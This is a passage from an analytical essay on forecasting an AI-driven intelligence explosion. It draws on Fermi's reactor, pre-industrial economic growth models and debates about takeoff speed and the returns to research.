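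With poor returns to research (*r* = 0.5), the ratio is 0.9 at *f* = 0.2, 0.75 at *f* = 0.5, and still 0.5 when AI does all the research (*f* = 1), so the line never reaches zero. With good returns (*r* = 1.5), the ratio is 0.7 at *f* = 0.2, 0.25 at *f* = 0.5, and zero at *f* = 0.67. An analyst with reliable values at *f* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.5 could extend the line to see whether it would reach zero before automation was complete.

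Fermi could measure the radius of his pile, but no one can observe *g*₀, the rate at which AI would be improving if AI weren't helping. Analysts have to estimate it from the growth of staff and compute and from the record of earlier years. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of improvement has about doubled. That would put the ratio near 0.5 if AI had caused the whole increase and growth had settled at its new rate. If growth is still responding to recent improvements, the loop gain is higher than that figure suggests.

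Fermi notes that the intensity of a pile just below criticality takes a long time to reach its final level, so for a while it climbs much as it would just above criticality. On the afternoon of 2 December, he calculated the rate of rise several times before announcing that the reaction was self-sustaining. Similarly, a few months of faster AI progress could be the start of an explosion or a rise towards a new steady pace.

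The line may also bend. The pile's curve flattened as it fell, so the early forecasts put the threshold too early. If *r* falls as AI takes over more of the work, the ratio for AI research could also flatten and never reach zero. If *r* rises, the ratio could fall faster than the early values suggest, and the forecast would put the threshold too late.

A direct test of uplift might help. As the pile neared its critical size, Fermi's team kept cadmium strips in it for safety and removed them once a day to check how close it was to critical. An AI company could do the reverse by having randomly chosen teams work without AI for a few weeks and comparing their progress with that of the other teams. This would measure uplift without anyone having to guess what the company's growth would have been without AI. Repeating the test with each new model would show how quickly uplift rises as AI improves,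 which is most of what an analyst needs to estimate *f*. The analyst would still need a separate estimate of *r*.

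## Did growth before the Industrial Revolution foretell it?

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's population and income per person began to rise together and kept rising. Economists have since reconstructed much of the earlier record, so we can ask what a forecaster in 1700 or 1750 could have predicted from good data. The period is a useful comparison for AI because many economists explain the change by a feedback loop, in which more people had more ideas and better technology supported more people.

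### The Malthusian economy

For most of history, better technology made populations larger but not richer. Thomas Malthus explained why in 1798. The supply of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the last. And when people live better, they marry earlier and more of their children survive. Suppose a new plough raises the harvest by a tenth. Everyone eats better for a while, and the population grows until the harvest is shared among so many people that each is as poor as before.

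This account fit the facts well for a long time. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) cites estimates that income per person in Europe did not grow between 500 and 1500, and that English wages bought about as much in 1800 as in 1300. Chinese farmers produced much more per acre than most other farmers, but their standard of living was no higher.

A forecaster who watched living standards would therefore have seen no trend for a thousand years, even while technology improved. Population was a better guide, because in such an economy it grows when technology improves.

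### Did population growth speed up?

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines Malthus's account with an assumption about invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = *gp*

Here *p* is population and *g* is research productivity per person. Kremer lets output be *Ap*^α on a fixed amount of land, where *A* is the level of technology and α, which is less than 1, measures how much output rises with labour. If population always adjusts until people are back at subsistence, technology that is 1% better supports 1/(1 − α)% more people. So

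growth rate of population = *gp*/(1 − α)

Here the growth rate rises in proportion to population, instead of staying constant as it does in exponential growth. The result is a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended such a curve and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in the late 1960s and has since halved, because richer parents have fewer children.

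Before the Industrial Revolution, population generally grew faster as it got larger. Kremer's figures imply that it grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. Over the whole period, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher.

Kremer also tested whether the pattern appeared before industry could have caused it, by running the regression on longer and longer stretches of history. By 4000 BC, population was a significant predictor of its own growth. It lost significance as the Roman Empire declined, and again after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, but was significant for most of the time after 1500. When he gave more weight to growth rates measured over longer periods, which suits uneven data better, it stayed significant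 throughout.

A significant pattern may still forecast poorly. The table extends Kremer's population figures for 1500 and 1700 in two simple ways, once at a steady growth rate and once with a growth rate proportional to population.

| Year | Steady growth (millions) | Accelerating growth (millions) | Kremer's figure (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 668 | 685 | 720 |
| 1800 | 731 | 780 | 900 |
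| 1850 | 800 | 906 | 1,200 |
| 1900 | 876 | 1,080 | 1,625 |

The accelerating forecast is better, but it predicts less than half of the growth that followed. The two forecasts also stay close together for a century, so someone in 1750 could hardly have told which was better.

### A series of jumps or one smooth curve?

Hanson, who preferred concepts from the study of economic growth in his debate with Yudkowsky, thinks that the economy has shifted to faster rates of growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes world output since two million BC as a combination of three modes, each with its own steady growth rate. In the 2000 version of the paper, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy has never doubled that quickly, because in the model it is still a mixture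 of farming and industry.

On this view, each mode starts out too small to notice. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of an otherwise stagnant economy and doubles every 6.3 years. After 40 years it has added only about 8% to total output, but after 63 years it is as large as the rest of the economy. Someone who measured the new sector separately would have decades more warning than someone who looked only at total output.

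The main alternative is a single process that speeds up as it grows. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models world output *y* with a growth rate that depends on *y* itself:

growth rate = *sy*^*B* + a constant + random shocks

In Roodman's model, growth is exponential apart from shocks if *B* is zero, and tends to accelerate as output rises if *B* is above zero. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. Actual world output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories he simulates with the fitted model, and on a suitable scale the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from the long-run trend.

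But that fit uses data from after the Industrial Revolution to judge whether it was surprising. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) describes a fairer test, in which Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and then simulated what might come next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so a forecaster with this model would have put the chance of such high output at about 5%. Roodman repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time with all the data up to the previous observation, and output was above the 90th percentile both times. Since 1990, output has been well below the middle of the simulated range. He concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

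The date would have been even harder to predict. In Roodman's simulations starting in 10,000 BC, growth explodes before 3000 BC in one simulated history and has not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

### How much can the early data support?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that growth had been accelerating since prehistory. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition explains this rise at least as well as a trend dating from prehistory.

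In the comments on the post, Garfinkel reports fitting a curve to population data up to 1700 in which the growth rate depends on population raised to the power *b*. Under Kremer's theory *b* is 1, and under steady exponential growth it is 0. Garfinkel's confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not reject steady exponential growth. He adds that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The two forecasts for 1800 in the table above differ by only 7%.

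Paul Christiano defended the view that growth had accelerated in the same discussion. If the population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it by 13,000 between 10,000 BC and the year 0. In Kremer's figures, it grew only about 40-fold over that earlier period, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano accepted that this conclusion depends heavily on the population in the year 0. If that population was large enough that it only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase for the earlier period, which is much closer to what historians believe. He also argued that bad data are no reason to prefer jumps, since a model with three separate growth rates needs more parameters than one smooth curve.

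Roodman replied that he was open to the idea that growth sped up in episodes, but pointed out that this would not make the future calmer. The growth jumps Hanson identified imply that the next mode could double output in days or weeks. I think the dispute matters less for whether growth can speed up again than for how much warning people would get, and the world data are too poor to settle how much.

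### What the English record shows

England's records are much better than the world's. Historians have manorial accounts from the thirteenth century and inventories of dead farmers' estates from the sixteenth, and can estimate the country's output year by year from about 1270. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) reports that income per person grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. *British economic growth*, by Broadberry and co-authors, estimates that income per person grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to more than double.

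Growth before the Industrial Revolution came in bursts. Income per person jumped after the Black Death, because the survivors had more land each. It then stayed roughly level from 1400 to 1650, rose quickly until 1700 while the population shrank slightly, and rose more slowly when the population began to grow again. Even in the first half of the nineteenth century, it grew a little more slowly than in the second half of the seventeenth. A forecaster in 1750 with Broadberry's series might reasonably have concluded that a growth spurt was ending.

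Unlike before, income kept rising while the population grew. Falls in income also became rarer and smaller, which Broadberry thinks mattered more than faster growth. A forecaster in 1750 would have had to separate improvements in technology from the effects of population to see this.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, do this for the years 1250 to 1870. Their simplest version uses the equation

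log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

In this equation, α measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. The estimate of 0.7 comes from the Black Death, which cut the population sharply and presumably had much less effect on productivity. If the population later grows by 10% and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Productivity had therefore hardly changed in more than three centuries. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

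The full model also includes capital, such as buildings and machines. It estimates that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Anyone looking only at wages would again have been misled, because wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity rose. Correcting wages for population serves much the same purpose as dividing *R*² by the neutron reading did for Fermi.

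Even with the correction, the change would have taken decades to detect. In the simplest version of the model, random shocks before 1600 typically moved productivity by about 3% in a decade, and their effects lasted. Growth of 2% a decade takes roughly 90 years to reach twice the change that such shocks would typically produce over the same period. A forecaster with perfect wage and population data would therefore have had to wait until about 1700 to be fairly sure that growth had begun in 1600. Even with data up to 1860, the simplest version gives only a 59% probability that the change came before 1640, though the fuller versions favour 1600 more strongly.

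### The limit that moved

A forecaster who knew that productivity was growing by 2% a decade would still not have predicted the growth of the nineteenth century. Much of the extra growth in output came from a change in the role of land. A pre-industrial economy needed land to grow food and firewood and to feed the animals that pulled its ploughs and carts. Coal and the steam engine provided energy without using fields or forests.

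Bouscasse and colleagues measure the change by how much output would rise if the country had 1% more land. They estimate 0.54% before 1760 and 0.29% by 1860, which means that population growth had become much less of a drag on living standards. If population and capital both doubled, with no new technology or land, the earlier figure implies that output would rise by 38% and income per person would fall by nearly a third. Under the later figure, output would rise by 64% and income per person would fall by less than a fifth.

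If Bouscasse and colleagues hold the role of land fixed, the same wages and population imply that productivity grew 16% per decade after 1800 instead of 5%. A forecaster in 1750 who had estimated the old relationship perfectly would still have gone wrong because the relationship changed, which is the problem Lucas described. AI researchers might loosen the compute bottleneck in a similar way, and we could not learn that in advance from past data.

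Adam Smith, Malthus and David Ricardo all wrote during the Industrial Revolution, and none of them foresaw the growth it would bring. Smith noted in 1776 that England produced much more than it had in 1660, but that every few years somebody published a book or pamphlet claiming to prove that the nation was in decline. He expected a country to stop growing once it had acquired all the riches that its soil, climate and position allowed. Malthus described the population trap just as Britain was getting out of it. Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing population would push farmers onto worse and worse land, raising rents and lowering profits until investment stopped.

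These predictions were reasonable, because centuries of evidence supported the theory. Anyone following Hanson's advice to trust concepts that have passed many tests would have favoured it. All three men understood that land limited growth, but they underestimated how far people could get round that limit.

### Could slow change have hidden a threshold?

Galor and Weil offer a theory in which a long period of near-stagnation brings about its own end. Like Kremer, they assume that more people have more ideas, so technology improves a little faster as the population grows. They add schooling, which has little value while technology hardly changes, because children can learn all they need by watching their parents. Schooling becomes more valuable once technology changes quickly enough to make the parents' knowledge out of date. Educated people then improve technology faster still, which makes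 schooling even more valuable.

While the population is small, progress is too slow to make education worthwhile, so this second loop does not operate. Income per person stays flat and the economy looks stable. But the population keeps growing slowly, and eventually progress becomes fast enough that parents start investing in education and growth takes off. At first people use some of the gains to have more children, but later they have fewer and educate them better, and income per person rises quickly. This approach is called unified growth theory because one model covers both the stagnation and the growth.

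If the theory is right, a forecaster should have watched population and schooling instead of income. But schooling would have given a late signal, because most of the increase in formal schooling came after growth had already sped up. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, those born in the 1850s averaged 5.2, and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1. Literacy, however, had been rising since the sixteenth century.

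We can't tell from the English data whether technology was improving slowly towards a threshold before 1600 or not improving at all. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade. Their own estimate for the period is zero, but its margin of error easily includes 0.4%.

Other mechanisms can produce a sudden rise. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) explains the Industrial Revolution with a model in which people make new goods by combining or modifying old ones. A forecaster who believed that theory would have counted kinds of goods rather than people or schools.

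### What warning was there, and how good was it?

The most useful early signs were changes in the structure of the economy. The share of English workers in agriculture began a long fall around 1600, according to research that Bouscasse and colleagues cite. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. People were already burning coal in place of wood, although Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little for growth before the nineteenth century. From these signs and productivity corrected for population, someone in 1700 could have inferred that England's economy had changed since 1500, but I can't find anything in them that would have shown how fast it would grow in 1850.

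Such trends would also have produced false alarms. Ancient Greece, ancient Rome, Song China, the Islamic world in its golden age and the Dutch Republic all had long periods of growth, some lasting centuries, without an industrial revolution. In the Malthusian model of Bouscasse and colleagues, modest productivity growth can keep wages high for a few hundred years, and wages fall back slowly once that growth stops. In 1700, England might have looked like another such case. We single out its seventeenth century because we know what followed, which makes the warning seem clearer than it was.

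Our imagined forecaster also had far better data than anyone alive at the time. Britain held its first census in 1801, and economists are still revising the history. An earlier productivity series by the economist Gregory Clark implies that England was no more productive in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues find a rise of 95% between 1500 and 1850. Their own estimates of the later acceleration have also changed, though every revision has kept 1600 as the start of growth. The draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) put productivity growth at 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Their 2023 draft put it at 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from the 1770s.

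People who study AI can measure it as it develops, which gives them a large advantage over anyone in 1700, but they may have much less time to use it. The first phase of English growth lasted about two centuries, from 1600 to 1810. At its growth rate in 1700, the world's population would also have taken about two centuries to double. Christiano suggests that the time before growth next speeds up tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. One transition is weak evidence for such a rule, but if it held for a technology that doubled every year, the equivalent of England's two centuries of warning would be about a year.

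## Does the feedback loop start all at once or by degrees?

How much warning people get depends on how gradually AI takes over research. If it takes over one task after another for years, analysts can measure the feedback loop while it is still weak. If nearly all the work passes to AI at once, they can learn very little about the loop from the trend up to that day.

### Mediocre AI before great AI

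In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that the feedback loop will start by degrees. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will build it first. Before AI makes researchers ten times as productive, a weaker AI will make them twice as productive, and companies will use it because even that is worth a great deal of money. Christiano also expects no jump when companies remove people from the process altogether, because he thinks those people will by then be improving the output only modestly.

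Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff is that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In the 2021 dialogue, he and Yudkowsky discussed a version of this idea for research. Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the pace of the whole field of AI research, after allowing for every bottleneck. He thought the pace might double again in six months, and then again in three. He expected a series of poor coding assistants, each a little better than the last, to speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened.

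Christiano allows one exception. He thinks a fast takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then started using it.

### Davidson's simulation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) simulates this gradual process. It defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. According to the full version, the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from handing it over and could rearrange their work within a year, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

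Davidson then divided a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. One clue was that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap. The speed depends on how fast software improves, how fast chips get cheaper and how fast companies increase spending on their largest training run. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks, which makes software and chips improve faster.

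With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasted about 12 years if AI did not help with research and about five years if it did. He also ran the model many times with inputs drawn from his ranges of uncertainty. The median was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median for tasks in software and hardware research alone was longer, at 4.3 years, because AI might start on those tasks well before it could do a fifth of the tasks in the whole economy.

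These estimates are from 2023, when Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks and his median date for automating all of them was 2043. They also can't settle whether automation comes by degrees, because the model assumes it does. In the model, AI improves continuously as research effort grows, and developers never need a new approach. Davidson allowed for sudden advances by adjusting the results by hand, which moved the fastest tenth of outcomes from under 0.8 years to under 0.3 years.

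### A gradual start and a steep finish

If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives

speedup = 1/(1 − *s*)

At 50%, 90% and 99%, the speedup is 2, 10 and 100, so each further percentage point adds more than the one before. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the speedup, from 90% to 91% adds 1.1, and from 98% to 99% adds 50.

The rise is even steeper if the speedup also brings the next stage of automation closer. In a hypothetical example, progress at the old human pace would raise *s* evenly from zero to 100% over ten years, but progress instead goes faster in proportion to the speedup, with no compute bottleneck.

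| Share of the work AI does | Speedup | Time left at the old pace | Time left with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 2 | 5 years | 15 months |
| 90% | 10 | 1 year | 18 days |
| 99% | 100 | 5 weeks | 4 hours |

In this example, AI takes three years and nine months to reach half of the work, instead of five years. At the same average pace, the other half would take another three years and nine months, but it takes 15 months. A process that starts gradually can therefore still end quickly, even when every step is smooth.

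The last rows are unrealistic, because researchers would run short of compute for experiments long before then. In the example, the last tasks are also as easy to automate as the first. If they are harder, each year of progress at the old pace might halve the work that people still do, so that *s* goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%. The speedup would then double every year without feedback, but with feedback each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in Christiano's guess of six months and then three.

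The same arithmetic can be used to argue against rapid change, since even a small share of hard-to-automate tasks limits the overall speedup. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, applied it to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman conceded having misread what the scenario means by a superhuman AI researcher, but still found the very high speedups hard to accept. The limit holds only while the hard-to-automate tasks go no faster than before. If they make up 1% of the work, the limit is a 100-fold speedup, but if AI learns to do them 30 times as fast as people, the limit rises to 3,000-fold.

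### What happens to the researchers whose work AI takes over?

The formula assumes that people move to the work that remains. Suppose a team has five programmers and five people who design experiments, and AI takes over all the programming. If the programmers can't design experiments, only five people still do, so the company saves five salaries but research goes no faster. If the programmers can, ten people now design experiments and the pace doubles.

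AI can also do far more of the automated work than people ever did, and some of that extra work may make up for scarce human effort. When code costs almost nothing, a team can try rough versions of twenty experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Davidson represents this with a number ρ, which is below zero when scarce tasks hold the rest back and more negative the more they do so. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the speedup is

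1/(1 − *s*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

If the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, ρ is minus infinity and the exponent is 1, which gives the same formula as before. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

| Share automated | People can't move | People move | People move and AI labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 1 | 4 | 64 |

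The speedups in the first two columns are based on the assumption that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. The third column uses Davidson's guess at how far it can, and he describes the evidence for that guess as only weakly relevant. He also notes that these gains are short-term, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

At 50% automation, then, the speedup could be anything from nothing to eightfold. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of uplift, and analysts have to measure the speedup directly.

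The order in which AI takes over tasks also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI agents completing software projects that would have taken people months, when the agents could easily test their own work and correct their mistakes. Not much AI research is like that. Many experiments are expensive, and someone has to decide which to run and what the results mean. On a hard AI research task, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by small adjustments. The post therefore predicted that excellent performance on easily checked tasks would bring a moderate speedup, and that companies would soon run into another bottleneck. It named poor judgement as a major bottleneck, and estimated in early 2026 that AI was at least several years from matching top experts at choosing how to spend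 expensive resources.

But AI may not need to match them to make a large difference. According to the same post, much of today's progress comes from fairly routine research, which very fast engineers with unremarkable judgement could greatly speed up. AI with moderately better judgement than it has now might work like such engineers, while people still supplied the ideas.

### Prototypes that don't fly

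Yudkowsky accepts that something slightly worse always comes first, but denies that it must come much earlier or have nearly as large an effect. In his dialogue with Christiano, he points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but not "prototypes that flew but 80% slower". The physics supports his example, because a wing's lift grows with the square of its speed. At a fifth of the speed, the same wing holds up only 4% of the aircraft's weight, so the aircraft stays on the ground.

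Yudkowsky gives the same answer to Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement. He says Christiano's argument works only if the gap between them is years, but it could be a month or an hour. Near *k* = 1, as in Fermi's pile, a tiny change is enough to go from one to the other. His main example is the human brain, which differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet people can do nuclear physics and chimpanzees can't do even a tenth as much.

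Christiano replied in the 2018 essay that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make each AI system as useful as they can. If general intelligence is valuable, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get a weak form of it early. Yudkowsky objects that this explains why AI might develop differently but not how it will develop. The human case shows that a small change in design can open up many fields at once.

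In the dialogue, Christiano says that what matters is whether people build the first working version before or after it would be a very big deal. He thinks they usually build it somewhat before. The Flyer is also an example of this. Flight had a sharp threshold, but aircraft became useful by degrees. The Flyer's first flight lasted 12 seconds, and years passed before aeroplanes had much effect on transport or war.

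Research could work the same way even if every task had its own threshold. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. If there were 60 equally large tasks and AI mastered them suddenly, but one at a time, the share of work it did would rise in steps of less than two percentage points. By the formula above, mastering the first task would speed research up by under 2%, while mastering the 59th would double the speedup from 30-fold to 60-fold.

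The loop starts all at once only if many tasks depend on the same missing ability. If 40 of the 60 tasks depended on it, the speedup would have stayed at 1.5 until the day AI acquired it, and the earlier record would not have shown how close that day was.

### A new kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is such an ability and that language models don't have it. Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, expects that they will never carry out large projects on their own, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue. He thinks someone will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the plan for the whole brain fits into a small genome. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design.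 Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that researchers are making up for not having it with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

If he is right, analysts are tracking trends in the wrong technology. He calls today's curves of performance against compute "just irrelevant" to the new kind of AI, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train it to human level. He expects that once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.

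He thinks most of the difficulty comes before anyone notices the new approach. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that level took very little more. Takeoff would therefore be fast even if AI gave no help with research, so the strength of the feedback loop would hardly matter.

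One objection is that if such a profitable idea existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes grants that such late breakthroughs are rare, but he lists a few, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that money does not always solve hard problems quickly, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues instead that companies have little reason to gamble on a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If the improvement stops, it argues, companies will try the alternatives they already know of until one works, and progress will resume from where it stopped at about the same rate. This assumes that the new approach would use large amounts of compute much as language models do, which Byrnes disputes. The post also estimates how soon a new approach might come, using the rule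 of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it has so far. Language models of the present type are nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years. For anyone who shares Byrnes's other assumptions, this chance is a reason to take his scenario more seriously.

Language models might also find the new approach themselves. Byrnes expected them to help only in the way that search engines and other research tools do. But if language models did most of the research behind the discovery, it would be a product of the feedback loop, and data on how fast they are taking over research would help predict when it would happen.

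Byrnes replies that he isn't sure he would even care, since he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. Smooth progress in language models is almost no evidence against his view of what follows, because he expects smooth progress right up to the break. The data bear mainly on whether language models reach full automation before people discover something else without them. The faster the models approach full automation, the less time people have to make that discovery.

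### From useful help to full replacement

If language models do get there, they still have to pass through several stages. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines three by asking what would happen if a field lost its people or its machines:

- **Adequacy:** without people, AI could still make some progress, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
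- **Supremacy:** progress would speed up without the people, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

Cotra applies each of these to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI.

A technology can be extremely useful without reaching even the first milestone, adequacy. Cotra guesses that harvests would fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their tractors and other machines. But the machines are not adequate, because they would stand idle without people. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research was probably in a similar position. Agents left to run it alone would get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks.

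The stages can be far apart. Suppose AI does 98% of the research instantly and the whole staff works on the last 2%, so research goes 50 times as fast as it did without AI. If AI can't do that last part at all, research stops when the staff leave. If AI can do it at a thousandth of the staff's speed, it has reached adequacy, but losing the staff would still cut the pace by 99.9%. AI reaches parity when it can do the last part at a fiftieth of the staff's speed, because AI alone would then make progress as fast as people alone. Cotra had earlier defined full automation as the point where firing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, which would require AI to do the last part more than three times as fast as the entire staff.

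In this example, AI has to become 150 times faster at the hardest part of the work between parity and full automation. There would be many intermediate stages to observe, but they might be short because research would already be moving at 50 times its old pace. Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years of April 2026 and parity perhaps two years after that. In the full post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she expected supremacy within one more year, because at parity the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands.

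AI may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it. A company could test for adequacy by leaving a small research programme entirely to AI for a few months and recording where the AI got stuck.

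## What do the returns to human research say about the feedback loop?

Long before AI did any research, people had to put in more and more effort to keep software improving at the same pace. Economists have used that record to estimate *r*, the returns to research. If AI researchers face the same returns as people did, *r* determines whether a fully automated feedback loop speeds up or slows down. Of the things analysts can measure before automation, *r* is the most directly relevant to what happens after it.

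### The growth model

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. For software, let *A* be efficiency and *L* research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

growth rate of *A* = θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team improves software half as fast once *A* has doubled.

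Suppose people do the research and their number grows steadily. The larger workforce pushes the growth of *A* up, and the shortage of easy ideas pushes it down. Growth settles where the two effects cancel, which happens when λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. So

*r* = λ/β = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *L*

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. As in the toy model, *L* then rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

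growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β) = *A*^(β(*r* − 1))

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down. The threshold is the same as before, because under full automation the loop gain equals *r*.

With β = 1, growth after ten doublings of *A* is four times as fast as at the start if *r* = 1.2, and a quarter as fast if *r* = 0.8. If the first doubling took a month, all ten would take about six months in the first case and 20 months in the second. Either way, software would become a thousand times as efficient in under two years, so returns below 1 don't guarantee slow progress.

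The constant θ affects the speed of progress but not its direction, so more productive research can make progress faster without making it self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists answered yes for nearly everything they could measure. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. For the American economy, they estimated research input by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. Between 1948 and 2014, this input grew by 5.2% a year and productivity by 1.4%, which implies an *r* of about 0.27. Their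 own, slightly different method gives 0.32. If software had returns that low and no duplicated effort, each doubling under full automation would take about five times as long as the one before.

The economy-wide figure is uncertain. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's model to the same data and got an *r* of 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that research input had no effect on productivity. The two series rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that for estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three.

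In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad uses findings like these to argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but those that remain are shrewder and live deeper down. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad adds that the cleverness or number of AI researchers would not rebut the claim, because it is about how much progress a fixed amount of research brings.

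But ideas also get harder to find during an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, and the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. The outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as much research as the last.

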